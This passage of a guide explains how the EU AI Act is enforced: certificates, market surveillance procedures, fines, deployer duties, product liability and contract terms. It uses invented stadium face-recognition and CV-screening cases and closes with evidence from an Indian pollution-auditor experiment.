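The CV tool has no certificate to lose. If its provider ignores its own findings, only an authority can restrict the tool's sale.

### Major and minor findings

Auditors who certify management systems under ISO/IEC 17021-1 grade a non-conformity as major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. Several minor findings about the same requirement can add up to a major one because they suggest that the fault is systematic. One unsigned test report would probably be minor, but twelve skipped reviews would probably be major because they raise doubts about whether the provider controls its releases.

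A notified body can use these non-conformity grades to decide how urgently the provider must act. But the AI Act does not contain them, so the body must also identify which requirement of the Act the provider has failed to meet. An authority can disagree with the body's grade.

The provider normally responds with a correction plan. For the skipped reviews, a good plan would have developers review the 12 changes now and find out why nobody did so at the time. If all 12 were urgent fixes on match days, when the only reviewer was off work, the provider could train a second reviewer and have the release software block any version without an approval. A plan that only reminds staff of the rules would not fix the cause. The auditors should check some months later whether the correction worked.

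### What a notified body can do to a certificate

If a notified body finds that an AI system no longer meets the requirements in Section 2, Article 44(3) requires the body to suspend, withdraw or restrict the system's certificate, unless the provider takes appropriate corrective action by a deadline the body sets. The body must act proportionately and give reasons for its decision.

For the stadium system, a restriction might limit the certificate to small ban lists. A suspension might last until a new version passes its tests, while a withdrawal would end the certificate permanently. The Act sets no maximum length for the deadline. The certificate remains valid until the notified body acts, but the provider's own duty to correct the system applies immediately.

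Without a valid certificate, the provider can no longer sell a system that needs assessment by a notified body. Once the missing standards exist, a provider that has applied them in full might try to switch to internal control. Article 43 does not expressly forbid this after a notified body withdraws a certificate, but the provider would have to declare that its system meets requirements the notified body has just found it does not meet.

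Article 45, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, requires the notified body to report every refusal, restriction, suspension and withdrawal to its notifying authority. It must also inform the other notified bodies, so a provider that fails with one cannot present itself to the next as a new case. (The exception is a restricted quality management approval, which the body has to report only to the notifying authority.)

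Article 45 does not require the notified body to tell the market surveillance authority or the stadiums about a suspension. Customers may not learn of it from the EU database either. The provider has to keep its entry up to date, but the entry has no field for a suspension. It contains only the certificate's type, number and expiry date, the name of the notified body and a copy of the certificate.

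The Act requires an appeal procedure for providers that disagree with a decision, but it does not specify who hears the appeal or whether the certificate stays valid in the meantime. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the people who handle an appeal must not be those who carried out the audit or made the decision. They may still work for the company that carried out the audit, so a provider might prefer to go to court.

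### Is a purely procedural failure enough?

Article 44(3) refers to an AI system that no longer meets the requirements in Section 2, but the duty to have a quality management system comes from Article 17, in Section 3. Read literally, Article 44(3) does not let a notified body withdraw the stadium system's certificate just because the provider no longer has anyone in charge of complaints. The Medical Device Regulation is broader, letting a notified body act against a certificate when the manufacturer no longer meets the regulation's requirements, including those on quality management.

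The AI Act's Section 2 requirements include some procedures, such as regular risk reviews under Article 9 and updates to technical documentation under Article 11. A provider that stops reviewing risks therefore fails to meet Section 2 even if its software works perfectly, and the notified body can act against the certificate.

For other procedures, the notified body can suspend or withdraw its approval of the quality management system. The Act implies this power but does not grant it directly. Point 5 of Annex VII provides for audits and an audit report but not for what follows a bad report, while Article 45 requires notified bodies to report the approvals they have suspended or withdrawn.

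| Failure | Can it cost the provider the certificate? | Can it cost the provider the approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews risks | Yes, under Article 9 | Yes |
| The technical documentation is out of date | Yes, under Article 11 | Yes, if the procedure for updating it has failed |
| Staff ignore the procedure for serious incidents | Not directly | Yes |
| The software makes too many false matches | Yes, under Article 15 | Only if the procedures have failed too |

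It is less clear whether a certificate remains valid if the provider loses approval of its quality management system. Under Annex VII, a provider can apply for a certificate only for an AI system that its quality management system covers, so the certificate partly depends on the approval. But no provision ends the certificate automatically. Notified bodies can avoid the problem by making the certificate valid only while the approval is.

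### The provider's own finding

Article 20 of the EU AI Act requires providers to act on non-conformity without waiting to be told. If a provider considers, or has reason to consider, that its high-risk system does not conform to the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. A failed test in the provider's files is such a reason, even if nobody there concluded that the system did not conform.

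A provider that withdraws the CV tool stops supplying it. In a recall, the provider also takes back or switches off the copies employers already have.

The provider must inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers, importers and authorised representative. It must inform the market surveillance authority only if the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In that case, it must also investigate the causes immediately and inform any notified body that issued a certificate for the system.

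If the CV tool's provider finds a wrong address in its declaration of conformity, it can correct the document without contacting an authority. But it has to inform the authority if it discovers that the tool marks down women, even if no applicant has complained. Such a report may lead to an investigation, which gives the provider a reason to play the problem down. But when an authority later decides on a fine, it can consider whether the provider reported the breach itself.

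### How an authority takes a system off the market

An investigation may start with an incident report, a check by the authority or a complaint. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain, including a rejected applicant. The main procedure is in the European Commission's *Article 79*, and Article 81 adds a review by the Commission:

1. **Evaluation.** If the authority has sufficient reason to consider that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it checks the system against all the requirements and obligations in the Act. Where fundamental rights are at risk, it cooperates with the national bodies that protect them.
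2. **Order.** If the system does not comply, the authority orders the provider, or another responsible company, to correct, withdraw or recall it. The deadline is at most 15 working days, or less if the law for the product sets a shorter one.
3. **Information.** If the problem extends beyond its own country, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states. The provider has to correct the system everywhere in the Union.
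4. **National ban.** If the provider does not do enough by the deadline, the authority restricts or prohibits the system on its national market, or has it withdrawn or recalled. It notifies the Commission and the other member states.
5. **Objections.** The other authorities and the Commission have three months to object. If none of them does, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must take appropriate measures on their own markets.
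6. **Review.** If another authority objects, or the Commission considers the measure unlawful, the Commission decides within six months of the notification in step 4. If it finds the measure justified, all member states must restrict the system. If not, the first state has to lift its measure.

For practices that the Act prohibits altogether, the three months become 30 days and the six months become 60 days.

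Suppose an authority orders the stadium system's provider to act on Monday 5 March 2029. The 15 working days end on Monday 26 March. The provider does nothing, so on Tuesday 3 April the authority bans the software in its country and notifies the other countries. If none of them objects by 3 July, they all have to follow. If one objects, the Commission has until 3 October to decide. The provider could keep selling the software in other countries for up to six months after the first ban, unless their authorities act sooner.

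A provider may be able to correct a manual within fifteen working days, but retraining a model may take months. If the provider cannot fix its software in time, it would have to withdraw it or at least switch off the function that causes the risk.

The provider has procedural rights under *Article 18* (2019) of the EU's market surveillance regulation, which applies to the order in step 2. The authority must state the exact grounds for the order and give the provider at least 10 working days to comment before issuing it, unless the matter is too urgent.

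### Systems in the wrong class

If the CV tool's provider had used the exemption in Article 6(3) and sold the tool as not high-risk, an authority that doubted this classification would evaluate it under Article 80. Because the tool profiles applicants, the authority would find it high-risk and order the provider to meet all the requirements by a deadline the authority sets. Article 80 gives no maximum for that deadline.

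A provider that misses the deadline faces fines, and the authority can ban the tool, as it can under Article 79. If the provider misclassified the tool to avoid the requirements, it faces fines under Article 80 even if it later complies. An authority would look for evidence of intent in the written reasoning for the exemption and in what staff knew when they wrote it.

Authorities can use the EU database to look for doubtful exemptions, but it will contain less information than the legislature originally planned. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) removes the requirements for providers to register a summary of their reasons and to list the countries where they sell the system. An authority can still see which condition of the exemption a provider relies on, but must request the reasoning.

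### Paperwork without harm, and harm without a breach

An authority can act on missing paperwork even if the system is harmless. The European Commission's *Article 83* lists seven formal faults:

- the CE marking is missing;
- the provider has affixed the CE marking incorrectly;
- there is no declaration of conformity;
- the declaration contains mistakes;
- the provider has not registered the system in the EU database;
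- the provider has not appointed an authorised representative where it needs one;
- the technical documentation is not available.

The authority sets a deadline for the provider to correct the non-conformity. If it persists, the authority must take proportionate measures to restrict or prohibit sales, or ensure that the provider withdraws or recalls the system. A CV tool that treats every applicant fairly could therefore be taken off the market if its provider refuses to register it.

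The list in Article 83 leaves out many procedural failures. It covers unavailable technical documentation but not poor documentation, and it omits the quality management system. If the CV tool's provider has no such system but the tool presents no risk, neither Article 79 nor Article 83 applies. The authority would have to use its general powers against non-compliant products under the market surveillance regulation, or seek a fine.

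*Article 82* of the Act covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. After an evaluation under Article 79, and after consulting the relevant body for fundamental rights, the authority must require measures that remove the risk. The provider must apply them to every copy it has supplied in the Union. The European Commission then decides whether the measures are justified and can propose others. The Act sets no time limit for this decision.

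A valid certificate therefore does not protect a provider from having to change its system. The four procedures differ mainly in what an authority has to find:

| Article | Breach needed? | Risk needed? | Time the provider has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | Yes | Yes | At most 15 working days |
| 80 | Yes, a wrong classification | No | Set by the authority |
| 82 | No | Yes | Set by the authority |
| 83 | Yes, one of seven formal faults | No | Set by the authority |

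### A missed review, a failed test and a harmful system

The following cases are invented and concern the stadium system, which has a certificate.

The provider's procedure requires a yearly review of all risks in addition to quarterly risk reviews. In 2029, nobody carries out the yearly review, and the auditors notice in December. Article 9 requires "regular" reviews but does not set a yearly interval, so the provider has broken a rule it made itself.

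If the quarterly reviews took place and little changed during the year, the auditors would probably grade the finding as minor and accept a plan to correct it. If the provider had added two stadiums and complaints had doubled, they would have good reason to grade it as major. The notified body could act against the certificate, but withdrawing it over one late review would hardly be proportionate. If the provider carries out the review in January, it keeps the certificate.

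A market surveillance authority would probably never hear of the case. Article 83 does not cover missed reviews, and Article 79 requires a risk.

At the same audit, the notified body uses its right to run additional tests. It films 3,000 volunteers who are not on the ban list of 500 people, and the software wrongly flags nine of them. The provider's limit is 1 in 1,000, or about three people in this test, so the software fails. Software exactly at the limit would produce nine or more false matches in only about 0.4% of such tests, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

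The software no longer meets Article 15, and the notified body sets a six-week deadline. Under Article 20, the provider has to act immediately. Because stewards may detain innocent people, the provider must also inform the authority. Retraining will take longer than six weeks, so the provider limits ban lists to 150 people in the meantime. The number of false matches rises roughly in proportion to the length of the list, so the limit should reduce the false match rate from 3 in 1,000 to about 0.9 in 1,000.

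If a new test confirms the improvement, the notified body can restrict the certificate to lists of that length until a better version is ready. If the provider does nothing, the notified body must at least restrict the certificate and would probably suspend or withdraw it. The authority could also order the provider to correct or withdraw the software within 15 working days.

Now suppose the software passes every test and the provider follows every procedure. At one game, the software correctly recognises a banned visitor. Stewards push through a packed stand to reach him, and several spectators fall down the steps and break bones. The authority evaluates the system and finds no breach, but under Article 82 it requires the provider to delay alerts until the visitor leaves the stand. The provider has to make this change for every stadium in the Union that uses the software, but it has not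 broken any rule that carries a fine.

The result would be different if any expert in crowd safety would have predicted the falls, because the provider would then have breached its duty under Article 9 to look for reasonably foreseeable risks. The authority would use Article 79, which has a shorter deadline, and the provider could be fined. The same is true if the provider learns of the accident and changes nothing before the next one. Because Article 9 is so broad, authorities may rarely find a harmful system that fully complies with the Act.

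### Fines

The Act leaves penalties to the member states but sets ceilings for the most important fines. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* gives the amended text of Article 99. The ceiling is either a fixed amount or a percentage of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year:

- for prohibited practices, €35 million or 7%;
- for breaches of most duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems, €15 million or 3%;
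- for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a notified body or authority, €7.5 million or 1%.

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for SMEs. The amendment extended the lower maximum to small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices.

| Company | Yearly turnover | Highest fine for breaching a provider's duties | For misleading answers | For prohibited practices |
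|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm | €2 billion | €60 million | €20 million | €140 million |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €3 million | €1 million | €35 million |
| SME | €20 million | €600,000 | €200,000 | €1.4 million |

Before the amendment, the small mid-cap in the table could have been fined up to €15 million for breaching a provider's duties, five times the current maximum.

These are maximum amounts, and actual fines may be far lower. Authorities must consider all relevant circumstances, such as how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether the company acted intentionally and whether it cooperated. Member states can also provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures. In some countries, courts rather than authorities will impose the fines. Notified bodies also face the ceiling of €15 million or 3%, for instance if they are not independent of the provider.

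The second ceiling covers the provider's duties in Article 16, which include meeting the requirements in Section 2, having a quality management system, completing the conformity assessment and taking corrective action. Article 16 does not mention the duty to report serious incidents. If the stadium system's provider has a good reporting procedure but conceals a broken wrist, the fine may therefore depend on national law, which must provide a penalty for every infringement. An authority could argue, however, that a procedure nobody follows is not "in place", so the provider has breached its duty to have a quality management system.

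### When the AI Office is in charge

For some systems, such as a CV tool built on a language model that the same company developed, the AI Office takes the place of the national authorities. It has all the powers of a market surveillance authority, but Articles 75a to 75d, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, regulate how it uses them.

The AI Office can ask for information informally or demand it by formal decision. During an inspection, it can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also order a company to explain its AI system, give access to it, or keep data that might serve as evidence. If it finds a breach, it can charge the company for the cost of the investigation.

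Under Article 75b, a company can offer commitments to settle a case. The CV tool's provider might promise to test every version for effects on applicants with career breaks. If the AI Office accepts, the promise becomes binding and the case ends without a finding of non-compliance. This saves time but may leave open whether the tool broke the law. The AI Office can reopen the case if the provider breaks its promise, the facts change materially or the decision rested on wrong information. Articles 79 to 83 do not give national authorities a similar option.

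If there is no settlement, the AI Office sends the company its preliminary findings. It can then adopt a decision that finds a breach, orders the company to comply within a reasonable period and imposes a fine. The ceiling of €15 million or 3% applies to a breach of any provision of the Act, including those not listed in Article 99(4). A provider that conceals a serious incident from the AI Office could therefore be fined up to this ceiling, but it is less certain whether a national authority could impose the same fine.

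The AI Office can also impose penalty payments for each day that a company refuses to cooperate or comply. The daily maximum is 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". Read literally, this could mean 5% of annual turnover for each day of delay, so 20 days would cost a company a full year's turnover. The legislature probably meant average daily turnover. For the large firm with €2 billion a year, the maximum would then be about €274,000 a day.

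A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Meanwhile, the national authority cannot start its own enforcement, because the AI Office has exclusive competence over the provider. The AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments and non-compliance, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase its fines.

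### When the notified body loses its designation

A provider can also lose its certificate without doing anything wrong. If a notified body is no longer independent or competent, or neglects its obligations, the notifying authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. The Commission can do so if the member state fails to act. The notified body then has 10 days to inform its clients. It must also suspend or withdraw any certificates that the notifying authority finds were wrongly issued.

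If the notifying authority withdraws a notified body's designation, Article 36 of the Act keeps each of the other certificates valid for nine months, provided that an authority in the provider's country confirms that the system presents no risk and another notified body confirms in writing that it takes over responsibility immediately. The new body must complete its assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal.

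Suppose the stadium system's notified body loses its designation on 1 June 2029. The certificate would stay valid until 1 March 2030, but the new body would have until 1 June 2030 to finish its assessment. To cover the gap, the national authority can extend the certificate by three months at a time, up to a total of 12 months. The text is unclear on whether this total includes the first nine months.

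When the notifying authority only suspends or restricts a notified body's designation, certificates can remain valid if the authority confirms within a month that the affected certificates create no risk and sets a timetable for the body to solve its problems. They can also remain valid if the authority confirms that the body will issue no relevant certificates during the suspension. If the body cannot supervise its existing certificates in the meantime, the provider has three months to confirm in writing that another notified body is doing so.

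A notified body that plans to close must warn providers at least a year ahead. Its certificates can remain valid for nine months after it closes, if another body has agreed in writing to take over.

All these rules depend on the provider being able to find another notified body. If only a few bodies can assess face recognition, they may all be busy, and a new one would have to accept responsibility for software it has never examined. The provider can make the handover easier by keeping its test reports, audit reports and correspondence in a form that another body can use immediately.

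## What a finding of non-conformity means for deployers

An employer that uses the CV tool has to decide what to do when the provider finds a fault, even though the employer takes no part in assessing the tool. The AI Act gives deployers duties of their own, mostly in Article 26.

### What the documents prove

A deployer can infer from a CE marking only that the provider claims conformity. If a notified body assessed the system, the body's identification number follows the marking. A stadium operator can look up that number in the Commission's public list to check what the body is designated to assess. The CV tool has no such number because its provider assessed it without a notified body.

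Other documents support different conclusions:

| Document | What a deployer can infer | What it cannot infer | How to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of conformity | The provider takes responsibility for the system's conformity | That an outsider tested the system | EU database |
| Notified body's certificate | An outside body found that the system met Section 2 | That the body has not suspended the certificate since | EU database |
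| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company runs an AI management system that meets the standard | That this particular tool conforms to the Act | From the provider, if it agrees |
| Instructions for use | The declared accuracy, known limits and oversight measures | That the tool works equally well for this deployer | The provider must supply them |
| Technical documentation and audit reports | How the provider tested the system and what auditors found | How later versions perform | From the provider, if it agrees |

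The instructions are the most useful document a deployer can insist on. Article 13, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, requires them to describe the known circumstances that affect accuracy and the foreseeable risks. But they need to give results for particular groups only "when appropriate". An employer might therefore find an overall accuracy figure but nothing about applicants with career breaks, so it should ask for those results before buying the system.

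### The deployer's own duties

Under Article 26, a deployer must:

- take measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them;
- monitor the system and pass relevant information to the provider;
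- keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
- tell people that it uses an Annex III system to make decisions about them or to help make them;
- cooperate with the authorities.

An employer that also uses the tool on its own staff, for example to choose whom to promote, must inform the workers and their representatives before doing so.

If a deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used according to the instructions, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. It must not wait for proof or an order. If a hiring system presents a risk only because recruiters ignore the instructions, the employer is breaching its own duty as deployer and has to correct that. A separate rule requires deployers to report serious incidents immediately,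 first to the provider.

Public authorities must also register their use of most Annex III systems in the EU database. If they find that the provider has not registered a system, they may not use it and must inform the provider or distributor. A ministry would have to reject an unregistered CV-screening tool even if it worked well. Article 26 contains no such ban for private employers, but a missing registration is a good reason for them to check whether the provider has met its other obligations.

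Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. It does not cover systems used in critical infrastructure. The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it could harm, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority.

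A ministry that uses the CV tool needs this assessment, but a private retailer doesn't. If the provider later announces a fault, the ministry may have to update its assessment. The amendment by the European Parliament and Council lets deployers refer to their data protection impact assessment where it already covers the same issues. They can't rely on it for unfair rejections if it doesn't cover them.

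### When the provider announces a problem

Suppose a retailer starts using version 3 of the CV tool in January 2028 and has scored 4,000 applications by September. The provider then announces a non-conformity. The retailer's obligations depend on the fault and on how the provider responds.

The provider's internal audit found a minor procedural non-conformity because staff held a risk review five weeks late. The review found no new risks, so the retailer can keep using the tool and has no reason to reopen earlier decisions. A late review may not trigger the provider's duty under Article 20 to inform deployers, so the retailer might never hear of it unless a contract requires notice.

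The provider discovers that version 3 scores applicants with career breaks 4 points too low, and promises a corrected version, 3.1, within a week. Because the fault may put women at a disadvantage, the retailer must stop using version 3. Recruiters can read the applications themselves until the update arrives. The provider must inform the retailer and the authority. Article 26 makes no exception for deployers that learn of a risk from the provider, so the retailer should also send the authority a short notice.

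The Act does not require the retailer to reconsider applicants it has rejected, but the retailer could still run the 4,000 applications through version 3.1. If 60 applicants now score above the cut-off, recruiters can read their applications for any jobs that are still open. If someone else already has the job, equality law determines whether the retailer owes the rejected applicant anything. The retailer can rerun the applications only if it still has the data. By September, it may lawfully have deleted the logs from January and February, and data protection law may have required it to delete the applications.

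A withdrawal does not cover copies already in use, so whether the retailer can keep using the tool depends on why it was withdrawn. If the provider refused to register it, the retailer may continue. If the tool discriminates, the retailer must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority.

The effect of a withdrawal is less clear for software that runs on the provider's servers, because a renewed subscription might count as a new supply. The retailer should ask the authority before renewing. The provider must tell its existing customers about the withdrawal. The withdrawal does not itself affect earlier decisions, but if discrimination was the reason for it, the retailer should check those decisions as it would after a corrective update.

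If the provider recalls the system, the retailer has to stop using it, because a recall also covers copies that the provider's customers already have. The provider informs the retailer and, if there is a risk, the authority. An authority can also send an order directly to the retailer, since the Act's term "operator" includes deployers. The retailer should save its logs before the provider switches off access, or it may not be able to find out whom the fault affected.

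Even a recall leaves earlier hiring decisions in place unless another law requires otherwise, because the Act does not require deployers to discard a recalled system's outputs. It does require this in other situations. For example, police who urgently use a high-risk system without prior authorisation must discard all its outputs if the authority later refuses authorisation.

Rejected applicants can still demand an explanation from the employer under Article 86 if a decision based on the tool's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their rights. The employer must then explain what role the tool played and the main elements of the decision. But the Act does not require the employer to tell applicants that the provider later found a fault, so many will not know they have a reason to ask.

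The AI Act settles only some of the questions that arise:

| Question | Answer in the Act | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| Must the employer stop using a tool that may present a risk? | Yes | An authority's order |
| When may it start again? | No general rule | The authority's order and the provider's evidence that the fault is gone |
| Must the provider report every audit finding to the employer? | No | The contract |
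| Does the employer get its money back? | No rule | The contract and national sales law |
| Must it reconsider rejected applicants? | No rule | Equality, employment and data protection law |

Member states may adopt rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better than the Act does, so employers' obligations can differ between countries.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer that tries to repair a faulty system itself can take on the provider's duties. Suppose the retailer's IT department retrains version 3 on the company's own hiring decisions instead of waiting for version 3.1. If this counts as a substantial modification, the retailer becomes the provider of the modified tool under Article 25. It then needs its own quality management system, technical documentation and conformity assessment.

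Changing a setting within the range the instructions allow does not have this effect. The instructions must list the changes the provider planned in advance, so the retailer can check the list before altering anything.

Rebranding the tool also makes a company its provider, although Article 25 allows a contract to allocate the obligations differently. It is unclear from the text whether such a contract binds an authority, so the company should not rely on the contract alone.

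A company that sets up a general office chatbot to rank applicants becomes a provider too.

In all these cases, the original provider must cooperate closely with the new one. The 2026 amendment specifies what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's duties;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

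The new provider can therefore obtain documents it could not demand as a deployer, though trade secrets remain protected. The original provider need not help if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A company that turns the office chatbot into a hiring tool against the original provider's terms would therefore have all of a provider's duties without a right to this help.

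### Claims for damage

The AI Act does not give injured people a right to compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, does so for some kinds of harm. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while the old directive from 1985 still covers earlier ones. Until a correction in May 2026, neither directive covered products placed on the market on 9 December 2026 itself.

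The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable even if they were not at fault. Its recitals expressly count providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

Only natural persons can claim, so the retailer cannot use the directive to recover the cost of a faulty CV tool. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. Discrimination or lost income alone is not enough, so a woman whom the tool ranks too low would usually have to rely on equality or data protection law.

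The directive is more useful to the stadium visitor who broke his wrist after a false match. He normally has to prove that the software was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But if he shows that the software breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of damage, the court must presume that it was defective. The provider can try to rebut the presumption.

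Under this rule, the kind of non-conformity matters. If the software makes too many false matches to satisfy Article 15, the visitor has a good argument for the presumption. The recitals also give the example of a product that lacks a legally required logging function. A late management review would rarely help him, because the presumption depends on a fault in the product. A recall is relevant evidence but does not create a presumption on its own.

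The visitor can also ask the court to order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as test reports, if he has enough evidence to make his claim plausible. If the provider refuses to comply, the court must presume a defect. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the visitor shows that the defect or link is likely.

The stewards' carelessness does not reduce what the provider owes the visitor, and the provider cannot exclude that liability in its contract with the stadium. The stadium may face a separate claim under national law for its stewards' conduct. If the stadium substantially modified the software without the provider's consent and then put it into service, it can also be liable as a manufacturer, unless it proves that the defect is in a part it did not change.

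Two dates limit these claims. A product sold in early 2027 can fall under the new directive, but a claimant cannot yet rely on a breach of the AI Act's requirements for Annex III systems, which apply only from December 2027. Member states also have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's overview, listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished and found no public progress in five other states. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant may be unable to rely on the directive directly against a private company.

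### What to ask for in the contract

Deployers have the most influence over a supplier before they sign a contract. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a theoretical model to explain why. A customer that cannot easily switch suppliers gains little from discovering a fault, so it monitors the system less. The supplier is then less likely to be caught and spends less on preventing harm. The supplier is also only as open to auditing as its customers require when they buy.

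In the model's numerical example, the probability of harm is 37% when switching is expensive and nobody audits the supplier independently. It falls to 27% when switching is cheap, and to zero when independent audits are added. The inputs are illustrative, so the example supports the direction of these effects but not their size.

The Act lets the AI Office recommend model terms for contracts between providers and their suppliers, but not for contracts between providers and deployers. An employer could ask the provider of the CV tool for the following:

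| Term | What the employer could request |
|---|---|
| Notice of findings | A message within two working days about any non-conformity that could affect scores, any order from an authority, and any suspended certificate |
| Audit summaries | A yearly summary of internal and external audits, with open findings and the deadlines for correcting them |
| Test results | Error rates for relevant groups of applicants, for each version |
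| Independent testing | The right to have an expert test the tool and to give the results to the authority |
| Updates | Notice before each change, with a statement of whether it needs a new conformity assessment |
| Logs | Access to the logs, a copy before any shutdown, and storage for long enough to deal with complaints |
| Suspension | No fees while a fault prevents the employer from using the tool |
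| Exit | The right to end the contract after a serious or repeated non-conformity, with a refund and the employer's data in a usable format |
| Costs | Payment for reviewing past applications and for claims that result from the provider's fault |

Providers will resist some of these terms. Full audit reports may contain trade secrets or details of other customers, so a summary is easier to obtain. A promise to pay for claims is worth little if the provider is a small company without insurance.

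A large employer may get most of the terms on the list, while a shop with 30 employees will probably have to accept the standard ones. If the shop can negotiate only a few points, it should choose notice of findings, access to logs and the right to leave the contract. Without notice, it may keep using a faulty tool. It needs the logs to find the applicants whom the fault affected, and the right to leave in case the provider does not correct the problem.

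## Do audited procedures lead to better results?

Auditing the stadium system's provider is worthwhile if stewards then confront fewer innocent visitors, and auditing the CV tool's provider if employers then reject fewer people unfairly. Nobody can measure either effect, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The evidence therefore comes mainly from pollution audits in India, a breast-implant fraud in France, and New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools.

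### The argument over procedures

Some laws require companies to plan for and control their own risks but largely let them choose the methods and targets. Scholars call this management-based regulation. The AI Act's rules on risk management and quality management work this way.

Supporters of the approach point out that outcomes are hard to observe. Serious injuries in a stadium are rare. Unfair rejections may be common, but nobody finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. By the time there is enough evidence to prove a fault, the CV tool may have ranked hundreds of thousands of people. But an auditor can find out within days whether the provider compares scores between groups.

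Critics reply that companies will concentrate on whatever the auditor looks at. Verma and colleagues quote Power, a scholar of accounting, who describes an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". To pass, a company has to produce records an auditor can inspect, such as minutes and signed reports, and this may leave developers less time for the software. In the same chapter, they quote Pentland, who argues that auditing turns management practices into "a form that auditors and the public can be comfortable with". The public can be comfortable with a CV tool for years without knowing that it discriminates.

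Burnat and Davidson call it "proxy compliance" when a supplier meets the visible requirements but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society. In their theoretical model, the supplier is only as open to auditing as its customers require, and it prevents harm only as far as the threat of a penalty makes prevention worthwhile.

How much it prevents depends on how much evidence its openness creates. In the simplest case, customers are so dependent on the supplier that they do no monitoring of their own. With the values in the paper's example, the supplier then reduces the probability of harm by:

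1 − e^(−*t*)

Here *t* is the required openness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without prevention, the probability of harm is 60%. If *t* is 0.2, a supplier that fully meets the visible requirement reduces this probability by only 18 percentage points, to 42%. If *t* is 1, the formula gives a reduction of 63 points, more than enough to eliminate the harm.

The formula's inputs are invented, but it suggests a reply to the critics, which is that records can reduce harm if they make faults provable and an authority then punishes them. Test logs with dates and version numbers are much more useful for proving faults than a fairness policy.

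Supporters also argue that technology changes faster than the law, whereas a provider can tighten its own limit on false matches with every version. But the provider can also choose a lenient limit. Burnat and Davidson, citing the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius among others, add that providers control much of the evidence, including the training data, the test methods and the conditions of access.

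This objection is weaker for the stadium system, because the notified body can demand the data, reject the limit and run its own tests. It applies in full to the CV tool until an authority investigates. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not find internal audits credible, partly because companies do them in different ways and rarely share the results.

Another argument for auditing procedures is that providers know their systems best, so an auditor achieves more by checking their work than by starting from nothing. But the provider usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor can keep clients by being lenient. Defenders of the system respond that lenient auditors risk their reputation and their permission to audit. An experiment in India measured how well the same risks kept pollution auditors honest.

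### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

The written rules require audit teams to renew their certification every two years and bar firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. An auditor that files inaccurate reports can lose its certification.

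Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with 473 factories over two years. They randomly selected about half of the factories for a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund. In the first year, this was 45,000 rupees, or about $900, which was enough to pay for proper measurements.
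- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without notice, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more, with fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The other factories still chose and paid their own auditors. They reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors therefore probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

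The repeat measurements revealed how far the reports were from the truth. The figures below are for suspended particles, an important air pollutant:

| System | Reading | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays | Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Factory chooses and pays | Just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
| New system | Just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 39% | 14% |

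Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system made such false reports about 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms.

The factories also polluted less under the new system. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the factories with the highest readings. These factories risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator kept for large violations. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the electricity or water of about one factory in ten. More honest audits might have had less effect where the regulator never acted on them.

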